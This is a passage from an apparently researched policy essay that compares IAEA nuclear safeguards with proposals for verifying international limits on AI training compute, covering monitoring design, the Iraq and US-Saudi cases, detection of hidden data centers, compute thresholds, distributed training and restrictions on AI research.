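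His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. This develops an idea from *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), in which Vaynman argues that new technology helps arms control if states can limit what it collects and prove to each other that they have done so, since without that proof more capable sensors are also better tools for spying.

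The INF negotiations show that states can escape the loop. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round, the United States proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the details of others. Both governments knew this arrangement could miss some violations, but the narrower measurement made it easier to reach an agreement, and they signed the treaty in 1987.

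The sensor was not the only change, though. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders also concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The sensor's task was also easy, because a single measurement at the gate could show whether a missile was banned. Verifying a compute limit requires records over weeks or months, and it is much harder to remove other information from a long record.

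A second Cold War case is less clear. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union rejected inspections. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit long-range missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which would mean that improved monitoring made agreement easier. Vaynman and Volpe instead argue that military missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. On either account, the two sides could agree because they no longer needed to enter each other's sites.

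The strength of Daley's loop therefore depends largely on how verification is designed. The loop is strongest if verifiers collect and keep raw data, because the monitored state cannot know what a future AI system will find there, and weaker if the data stay with the operator and only an agreed result leaves the site. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose works partly in this second way, since the verifier receives only hashes. A power probe could likewise process its readings on site and report only whether they matched the declared work.

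How much inspections reveal also depends on where the limit is set. At the MIRI draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, inspections would expose much ordinary research. A limit of 10^26 FLOP with no rules on training methods would allow much coarser checks on far fewer runs.

The design of inspections has less effect on what happens after the results are reported. No filter can stop a state's intelligence agencies from combining the official results with what they already know, or domestic opponents from demanding more. Inspections may also burden the two countries unequally. American AI companies and their data centers are already fairly visible, so the same inspection might reveal more new information about China's.

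The exposure a government will accept also depends on how much it fears an AI race. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) judged states less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a fairly low priority. It suggested that this could change as the risks became more pressing. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, greater fear of a race increases S, which lowers the detection rate an agreement needs.

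Daley also recommends that the two sides test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate, measuring what it detects and what information it leaks. Objections would then have to be based on measured results. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

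## Finding undeclared nuclear sites and hidden data centers

The methods described so far mostly start from a site that the state has declared. A state that wants to cheat can open those sites to inspectors and do its forbidden work elsewhere. Premise 5 is that verifiers can find hidden chips. The IAEA has struggled to find hidden nuclear sites since at least the 1980s, when it missed a large one in Iraq.

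### How Iraq passed its inspections

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Most of its declared nuclear material was fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, a large complex near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors came about twice a year, checked the fuel against the records, and found it all there.

Meanwhile, Iraq was enriching uranium that it had not declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to inspect anywhere in the country, and within months inspectors had uncovered a program that employed thousands of people. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, used large electromagnets to separate uranium-235, a method other countries had abandoned decades earlier. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings near the ones inspectors had been visiting. Iraqi scientists had also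 irradiated undeclared uranium in a declared reactor and extracted a few grams of plutonium.

The inspectors correctly verified what had been declared, but the declaration was very incomplete. The undeclared uranium never entered the accounts, and on routine inspections the inspectors could not go beyond the agreed points into neighboring buildings. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection, but it had little information to justify one.

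### What the Additional Protocol added

*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) traces the 1997 Additional Protocol to gaps that secret programs in Iraq and North Korea had exposed. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, inspections apply only to sites with nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the protocol extends inspections to sites that support a nuclear program but hold no nuclear material, such as research laboratories, uranium mines and factories that make enrichment centrifuges. The state also has to report relevant research and imports. To hide an enrichment plant, it would also have to leave the centrifuge factory, the research and the imports out of its reports.

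Complementary access lets inspectors follow up on inconsistencies and take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. The protocol also allows inspectors to sample air, water or soil across a wide area, but the IAEA's board must first approve the procedures.

The IAEA can buy satellite images and read the news without the protocol, but the protocol's wider declarations make both more useful. If an image shows a new building on a nuclear site and the state's description omits it, analysts can ask specifically about that building.

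The IAEA has also defined a model undeclared facility, with help from experts from 13 countries and the European Commission. The model includes standard times for processing one significant quantity of nuclear material and a list of the equipment, industry and knowledge such a facility would need. Analysts use it to estimate how long a given state would need to complete a secret route to a weapon. An AI inspectorate could similarly define a model hidden data center, with a typical chip count, power supply, cooling system and staff.

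All of this depends on a state's consent. At the end of June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force. Iran applied the protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021, after the United States left the deal.

### What a swipe sample can show

In environmental sampling, inspectors usually wipe a surface with a small cotton cloth, seal the cloth in a bag, and send it to a laboratory. The laboratory searches the cloth for single particles of uranium and measures the share of uranium-235 in each. A particle a thousandth of a millimeter across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, but it contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a measurement. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle at 60% means that someone has enriched uranium.

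Even a well-run plant releases such particles. They settle in cracks and ventilation ducts and can remain there for years after the operator removes the machines.

However, a particle does not show where the enrichment took place. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and Iran said they had arrived on used centrifuge parts from abroad. After two years of investigation, the agency concluded that the evidence tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles. A positive sample therefore gives inspectors a strong reason to ask questions, but they may still need records, interviews and samples from other countries to answer them.

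### Saudi Arabia and the covered sites

A nuclear agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 gives inspectors strong access to some declared sites and no new access anywhere else. It would let American companies supply reactors and fuel to Saudi Arabia, and could allow uranium enrichment there if a two-year joint study supports it. American governments had long pressed Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol first, but the Trump administration dropped that demand and negotiated a separate safeguards text for the IAEA to carry out.

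All enrichment, reprocessing and fuel fabrication under the agreement must take place on "covered sites". As the Arms Control Association explains, Saudi Arabia has to list these sites, describe each building where joint work takes place, and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors can go anywhere on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there.

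Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, defended the text on 18 November. In The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, he called it "a very satisfactory outcome" for the specific agreement. He acknowledged that the Additional Protocol provides more access and suggested that Saudi Arabia might adopt it later. Gulf News' *UN watchdog welcomes safeguards in US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement* reports that Grossi also said the text fits the IAEA's legal framework and that Saudi Arabia has volunteered for further measures. The IAEA's board then approved the text, according to diplomats who spoke to Reuters and are cited in The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*.

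The text is an improvement on the recent past. Until the end of 2024, Saudi Arabia had the old exemption that suspends the IAEA's right to verify, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. But Grossi is not a neutral judge, because he is running for UN secretary-general and the United States could veto him.

The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that the text does not cover uranium mines, mills and some research, and grants no complementary access to follow up on signs of secret work. The association also fears that other states will demand the same terms. The Saudi crown prince has said that his country would build a nuclear weapon if Iran did. In NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), Matthew Bunn of Harvard says Iran is now less likely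 to accept intrusive inspections itself.

The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken the NPT, but the Saudi government has declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah. The new text would not allow inspectors to visit the site. They would need a special inspection under the country's comprehensive safeguards agreement, a power the IAEA has hardly ever used.

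Grossi's defense is about verifying the joint projects, which inspectors can probably do. The critics ask whether inspectors could find a project that Saudi Arabia kept secret, and that is the question that matters for premise 5. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that the agreement was expected to enter into force later in December 2026.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

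*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) divides the enforcement of a compute limit into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. It concludes that finding existing chips will become infeasible first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

The first two tasks concern chips that verifiers know about. As a last resort, verifiers can have the power cut at a monitored site or halt production at the few factories that make the chips, but they cannot have the power cut at a site they have not found.

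If inspectors can track new chips, the search for hidden data centers has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins, because those sites will receive no more chips. The IAEA did something similar in South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991 after secretly building and dismantling nuclear weapons. Inspectors spent about two years checking whether South Africa's first declaration included all its enriched uranium, partly by studying old operating records from the country's enrichment plant. But South Africa cooperated with the inspectors, which a government hiding chips would not do.

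Most proposals for AI agreements focus mainly on monitored sites and new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into 34 kinds, of which fifteen apply to monitored sites, eleven to new chips, and only eight to hidden sites. Two of the proposals include no measures for hidden sites.

### What is visible at each size

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates with the time each site would need for a training run, at 40% of peak speed.

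| H100-equivalents | Power | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Yes | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | 80 years | 290 days |

Detection from above depends mainly on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s turns about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat, which it usually removes with tall cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

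A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also photograph only the outside, and the state can forbid them to fly over.

The estimates in the table assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and they become much less certain if someone is. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, and they describe the question as under-investigated. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000, well within that range.

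Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, verifiers could tolerate missing a single site with 1,000 chips, because the site would need eight years to exceed the limit. Under the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft, the same site could exceed the limit in a month.

### Four missed data centers

The claim that satellites can find sites of 10 megawatts relies heavily on one experiment. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that uses satellite images to classify whether a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it correctly identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

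Four sites are too few to show much, since a program that recognized half of all small data centers would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could become unreliable anywhere in that range. The perfect score for larger sites is stronger evidence if there were many of them. At 95% confidence, finding 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%, and finding 100 out of 100 with a rate of up to 3%.

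Cooling provides some independent support for the boundary, because cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. But 10 megawatts corresponds to 10,000 H100-equivalents only if the chips are as energy-efficient as H100s. Chips that do twice as much arithmetic per watt would need about 5 megawatts for the same computing power, and the sample has no sites of that size.

False alarms are another problem. If a search covered 100,000 large buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to check 1,000 ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They argue that it shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

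Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than knowing where to look. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and uses older images to determine when construction began. If it cannot find a site in published images, it searches documents such as building permits for a more precise address. But Epoch warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some data centers may be too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

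That is ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. The difference may come from resources, since Epoch is a small research group that mostly follows public leads, whereas an intelligence agency could search a whole country systematically. Neither could tell from an image alone who was using the chips or for what.

### Electricity and sales records

Electricity records can reveal data centers in buildings that look ordinary from above. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but data centers draw it around the clock at a fairly steady rate. So do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has 137 identified cryptocurrency sites, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. A steady load of 10 megawatts is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that a site is training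 AI.

The number of candidate sites rises quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the IAEA's pace of about 3,000 verifications a year, inspectors could visit every site in the first group within six months, but the second group would take three to ten years. These estimates exclude the millions of other businesses with similar loads.

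Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, so that combining them narrows the search more than using either alone. The two sources are less independent than this suggests, because a hospital with large chillers visible from above also uses a lot of electricity. The most useful finding would be a mismatch, such as a small warehouse that uses as much electricity as a factory.

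Utilities would also have to hand over the records, so this evidence is better suited to catching a company deceiving its government than a government deceiving inspectors.

Unlike satellite images, sales records can show how many chips are missing. They identify a buyer but often not a location, and about 4.5 million H100-equivalents have no named owner in public estimates. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips. A supplier of transformers or chillers may know an address that the chip seller does not, but small orders of this equipment are hard to distinguish from those of any other business.

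### Spies, staff and whistleblowers

People can report what a site is for, which images and bills don't show. Scher and Thiergart think human sources, including spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews, could be used within a year. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include whistleblower protections.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. Suppose each person who knows about a secret training run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 94% with 287 people, the number of contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, and 18% with 20 people. In practice a government can frighten all of them at once, so a whistleblower program has to offer a safe way to make contact and, for people in a hostile state, probably protection abroad for them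 and their families.

Iraq provides evidence both for and against relying on defectors. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large archive of documents that inspectors had not found in four years of searching. A few years later another Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for the 2003 war. Tips from defectors therefore need to be checked, preferably by someone who can visit the site.

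Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, but this provides only weak evidence of a hidden data center. A training run's heavy data traffic stays inside the building, and what crosses the internet looks much like other traffic.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would combine most of these sources. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips, and verifiers could visit suspected sites through challenge inspections. A visit would quickly show whether a building contained thousands of servers. The US–Saudi text limits short-notice access to covered sites. If a compute agreement similarly limited inspectors to registered data centers, they could photograph a suspicious building but not enter it.

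The search should include declared sites too, since some of Iraq's secret nuclear work took place at Tuwaitha, a declared site. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that nobody builds a data center with undeclared space for more chips.

### Computation leaves no particles

Unlike uranium enrichment, computation leaves no trace that a swipe sample could detect. It changes electrical charges in chips and memory, and later computations overwrite them. The heat from the chips disperses, and it is the same whether they were training a model or rendering a film. Dust from an abandoned data center might show that electronic equipment had been there, but not what it had computed.

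A trained model remains after training ends, but its owner can store it anywhere. If a state began using a model far more capable than its declared training could explain, other states would have reason to suspect undeclared training. They would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a better training method or a stolen model.

The chips are better evidence. They last for years, and an unregistered H100 shows that a declaration was incomplete, no matter when inspectors find it. It does not show that anyone exceeded the training limit, so a treaty would have to make possessing unregistered chips a violation in itself. The MIRI draft does this for any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Similarly, Iraq violated its nuclear safeguards agreement by enriching uranium without declaring it, even though it had not built a bomb.

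## How large a violation must be detected, and how soon

Verifiers have to find smaller hidden sites if a forbidden training run can be small, and they have to look more often if it can be completed quickly. In the 1970s, the IAEA settled the equivalent questions for nuclear material by setting an amount for each kind of material and a time within which inspectors should notice a loss. A compute limit would need similar numbers, and choosing them tests premise 1, that dangerous training needs many specialized chips.

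### Eight kilograms and one month

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in processing and machining, so a bomb made from one significant quantity would contain less.

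The time limits are based on conversion times. A conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for pure compounds | One month |
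| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as for plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The quantities look high compared with the amounts used in real weapons. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kg is enough for one device. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kg. They wanted the IAEA to cut its figures for weapon-usable material to about an eighth.

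A smaller significant quantity would make little difference at a plant the size of Rokkasho, because a yearly balance there cannot reliably detect a loss of less than about 33 of the current significant quantities. It would matter more where inspectors count items, since they would have to check a larger sample to catch a smaller theft.

The detection goals are open to a similar objection. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have bomb parts within ten days, about three weeks before the goal requires the IAEA to notice.

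### A significant quantity of computation

The AI counterpart would be the amount of training compute for which the possibility of creating a dangerous model cannot be excluded. Nobody can calculate that amount the way physicists can calculate how much plutonium sustains a chain reaction. This uncertainty is one reason Scher and colleagues set the limit in the MIRI draft so low.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and the plan *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) both propose a cap a thousand times higher. The table uses a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

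| Proposal | Cap on training compute (FLOP) | Monitoring, reporting or licensing starts at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The entry for 10^25 is less firm than it looks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions the figure only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, although Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a prohibition and Koopmanschap helped write both papers.

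Training compute figures for existing models show which of them each cap would have prevented. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists developer-reported figures of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, along with Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Scher and colleagues give about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. All five models are above the MIRI draft's cap, and three are above 10^25. None is close to 10^27, which Aguirre described in March 2025 as more compute than had been used to train any system. Developers of the newest models often keep the figure secret, so this list is weak evidence about the frontier in late 2026.

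The caps differ partly because they have different aims. Aguirre's is meant to stop runaway superintelligence, while the MIRI draft's is meant to stop progress well before that point. Aguirre calls compute limits "a somewhat blunt tool" against lesser systems and would restrain those mainly by making developers liable for harm.

With the methods used for DeepSeek-V3, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would probably produce a model weaker than some that anyone can already download, so a violation of the 10^24 limit would not be comparable to making one bomb. The limit is low mainly to guard against what 10^24 FLOP might produce in a few years.

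### How long a forbidden run takes

An H100 with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% of that, performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day.

A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, which the violator can divide among any number of chips.

| Cap (FLOP) | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
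| 10^25 | 50 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 5,000 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

The time a violator needs to complete a training run is the closest AI equivalent to a conversion time. The IAEA can set one conversion time for all plutonium metal, but the length of a training run depends on how many chips the violator uses, so each size of site needs its own detection goal.

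Even on the MIRI draft's faster estimate, 16 chips would take two years to reach the main limit, so they pose little threat to it. But the draft's separate limit for further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP, which takes only 2,900 chip-days. Sixteen chips could reach that limit in six months, or in about ten weeks on the draft's assumptions, and sets of that size would go unmonitored under the draft.

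To stop a run before it ends, verifiers need

time between checks + time to respond < chip-days needed ÷ number of chips.

If inspectors check once a month and need two weeks to confirm a violation and have the chips switched off, they can stop a run before it exceeds the cap at sites with up to about 660 H100s under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 6,600 under 10^25 and 660,000 under 10^27. The IAEA's one-month goal would work for all but the very largest data centers under the 10^27 cap, but under the 10^24 cap a site with 10,000 H100s could complete ten forbidden runs between monthly checks.

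Under a low cap, instruments at large sites would have to continuously record what the chips do, and someone would have to review the results at least daily.

Detecting a violation late is probably worse for AI than for plutonium. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium after two months can still weigh and seal it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that no one can verify that every copy of a trained model has been deleted, even if the owner has deleted them all. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, verifiers would have to monitor inference too, including on very small clusters.

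### Slow violations

A violator can also work slowly. Over two years, it would need only about 40 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP. Gradual theft of plutonium poses the same difficulty.

Waiting has a cost, however. A developer that starts a very long run today may lose to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman uses a formula from earlier work by Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

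T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I).

The three terms are the yearly growth rates, as natural logarithms, of computing power per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates of 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year, this gives

1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.38 years,

or about four and a half months. An agreement that slowed all three would make patience more worthwhile. Rahman assumes growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year under the MIRI draft, which extends the longest sensible run to about two years. Inspectors would then have longer to discover a run, but they would be looking for a much smaller one.

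### Better training methods lower the requirement

The significant quantity of plutonium has stayed the same for decades because it depends on physics. But the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as developers improve their methods and data, and researchers disagree widely about how fast. Barnett cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold drop a year, and Aguirre cites an older study of image recognition that found about 2.5-fold.

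Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. As Rahman notes, the 3-fold estimate is for pretraining. One that also counts later training stages could be much higher. Some improvements also help more at one scale than another, so a rate measured on the largest models may not apply to a small hidden run.

The table shows how many H100s a violator would need in a 100-day run to match the abilities that a 10^26 FLOP run produces today. Rahman assumes the 1.5-fold rate under an agreement that restricts research.

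| Yearly fall in computation needed | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 29,000 | 19,000 | 13,000 | 5,700 |
| 3-fold | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 360 |
| 60-fold | 29,000 | 480 | 8 | Less than 1 |

Nobody knows whether a 60-fold rate could last even two years. If it did, eight chips would be enough, and premise 1 would be false. At 3-fold, the premise would hold longer, but within four years the run would fit in a building that satellites cannot distinguish from any other.

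### Starting from a finished model, or running it for longer

A violator can start from an existing model. DeepSeek made its R1 reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to V3, which it had already trained. Anyone with a copy of a strong model can likewise improve it without repeating the pretraining. Similarly, roughly two-thirds of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapon grade is done by the time it is low-enriched.

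The MIRI draft's separate 10^23 limit addresses this. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would instead require a license for any change that makes a model more capable, however little computation the change takes. To enforce that, someone would have to test the model before and after the change, so counting chips or operations would not be enough.

Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer. This extra computation is inference, so a limit on training does not restrict it. Barnett thinks the danger may be manageable if it arises only with a very large amount of inference, since only big clusters could supply that much and verifiers would already be monitoring them.

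Aguirre proposes restricting inference directly by capping any AI system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s, the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s. *A Narrow Path* proposes a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s. Under limits like these, verifiers would have to find out how many chips serve each model, as well as whether anyone is training.

### Training spread over many sites

Training methods that need little communication between groups of chips could also let a violator spread a run over many sites. In May 2026, Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, published a model of what a well-funded developer could do with these methods. It assumes many sites connected by ordinary broadband, each small enough to escape even the MIRI draft's register.

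He concludes that such a developer could exceed every compute threshold in current law and in the proposals he examined. He estimates that the hardware would cost under $2 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The EU's AI Act imposes safety or reporting duties on developers at 10^25 FLOP, and a California law does so at 10^26.

No published run of this kind comes close to the larger scales. The largest one Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI draft's cap. He took his main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel, but some of his scenarios have up to 250 times as many. He considers the general finding robust but the exact numbers above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

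A developer can also exceed a limit without building a powerful model. Spreading training across small sites wastes computation, and each site can hold only a fairly small model, which gains less and less from further training. Rahman estimates that a dispersed run counted as 10^26 FLOP would produce a model no better than one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in one place. He thinks this adjustment is somewhat too harsh, because developers often choose smaller models to make them cheaper to run. Even so, his results are much stronger evidence that someone could break a low limit this way than that someone could secretly match the frontier.

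Rahman also rates six countermeasures. He expects whistleblower rewards and a chip register with location checks to be highly effective against companies and other private groups, but he rates none of the six above "medium" against a state. He rates internet traffic monitoring lowest, because the data are encrypted and their volume need not be unusual.

### What governments could not undo

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and judges whether they could recover from each. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. He thinks the same of creating a dangerous model. Regaining control of chips that had spread to many untraceable owners would be difficult but possible, while governments that refused inspections could change their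 minds later.

Some of these losses make others worse. For example, distributed training is more dangerous if there are more untracked chips to use for it.

Barnett recommends that governments act early but does not set a deadline. He argues that there may be no visible point of no return, since nobody knows how much untracked hardware is too much, or knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. His proposals include tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centers instead.

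These are one researcher's judgments, and Barnett, like Rahman, works at the institute that drafted the agreement. A government that doubts the danger could take the lack of a clear deadline as a reason to wait. But Barnett's case for tracking chips does not depend on knowing the deadline, because recording who buys a chip is fairly cheap at the time of sale, while finding the chip years later may be impossible.

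### Lower limits and smaller registers

If dangerous training needs less computation each year, states could keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel regularly review the limit, guided by standard tests of model ability. When a new model matched an older one's scores with less computation, the panel could reduce the limit. But the panel would know only about models that developers let it test, so it would miss a better method used in a secret project. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin, mainly because the tests are imprecise.

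Each reduction also makes hidden sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even monitoring declared sites would cost more, because more people would have the means to break the rules.

A register could cover smaller holdings of chips to compensate. The MIRI draft already sets its threshold at the computing power of 16 H100s, but Rahman found that some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site below the threshold could hold a larger model than intended. He would also register any set of chips with more memory than 16 H100s. By his estimate, a violator would then need about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality, and the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run would rise by about half.

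That is not much of a financial obstacle for a state. The additional sites may matter more, because each needs equipment, electricity and people to install and repair the chips, and any of these could reveal the project.

### Restricting the research itself

The remaining option is to slow the search for better methods by forbidding some kinds of AI research, as the MIRI draft would. Nuclear safeguards are of little use as a model here, because the Additional Protocol requires states to report certain research but does not ban it.

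*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) considers how states could check that others were complying with such restrictions. Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, leaves open which research an agreement should forbid. He describes 28 possible mechanisms, from whistleblower rewards to sting operations, and says that some may turn out to be undesirable.

The main difficulty is that AI research can take very little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, or with about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

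However, many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so researchers need bigger and more visible tests to learn which are worth using. The necessary skills are also rare. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people matter to frontier research, which is few enough for verifiers to interview many of them. He expects most people to obey a legal ban, and guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls that figure speculative.

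For companies that declare their work, Scher favors automated checks, such as AI auditors that read the company's code. Inspectors could also review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for new methods. If a secret laboratory discovered a better method and tried to use it in a large registered data center, this review might expose it. The review would not help if the laboratory had enough hidden chips to do the training itself.

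Secret data centers are therefore the hardest problem here too. States would restrict research that reduces the compute that dangerous training needs, because such training could otherwise be done at sites that nobody can find. But much of this research can already be done at such sites.

Automation could remove some of the remaining ways to detect a secret project. Such a project currently needs skilled people, who may be missed at their old jobs or decide to talk. If AI systems could do the research, the project might need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Intensive monitoring of AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but verifiers could monitor only systems running on chips they had already found. Scher is uncertain how easily states could verify a research ban. He also warns that a government could use its verification powers for political repression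 or to suppress legitimate research.

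## What happens after a breach or a refusal of access

Premise 6 requires inspectors to detect a violation in time and other states to respond harshly enough to make the government regret cheating. The IAEA cannot impose such a response itself. It has no power to seize material, and a government can order its inspectors to leave. The agency can tell other governments what it has found, or that a state is keeping it out, but those governments decide what to do about it.

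### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's founding statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the breach to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also end technical assistance and suspend the state's rights as a member.

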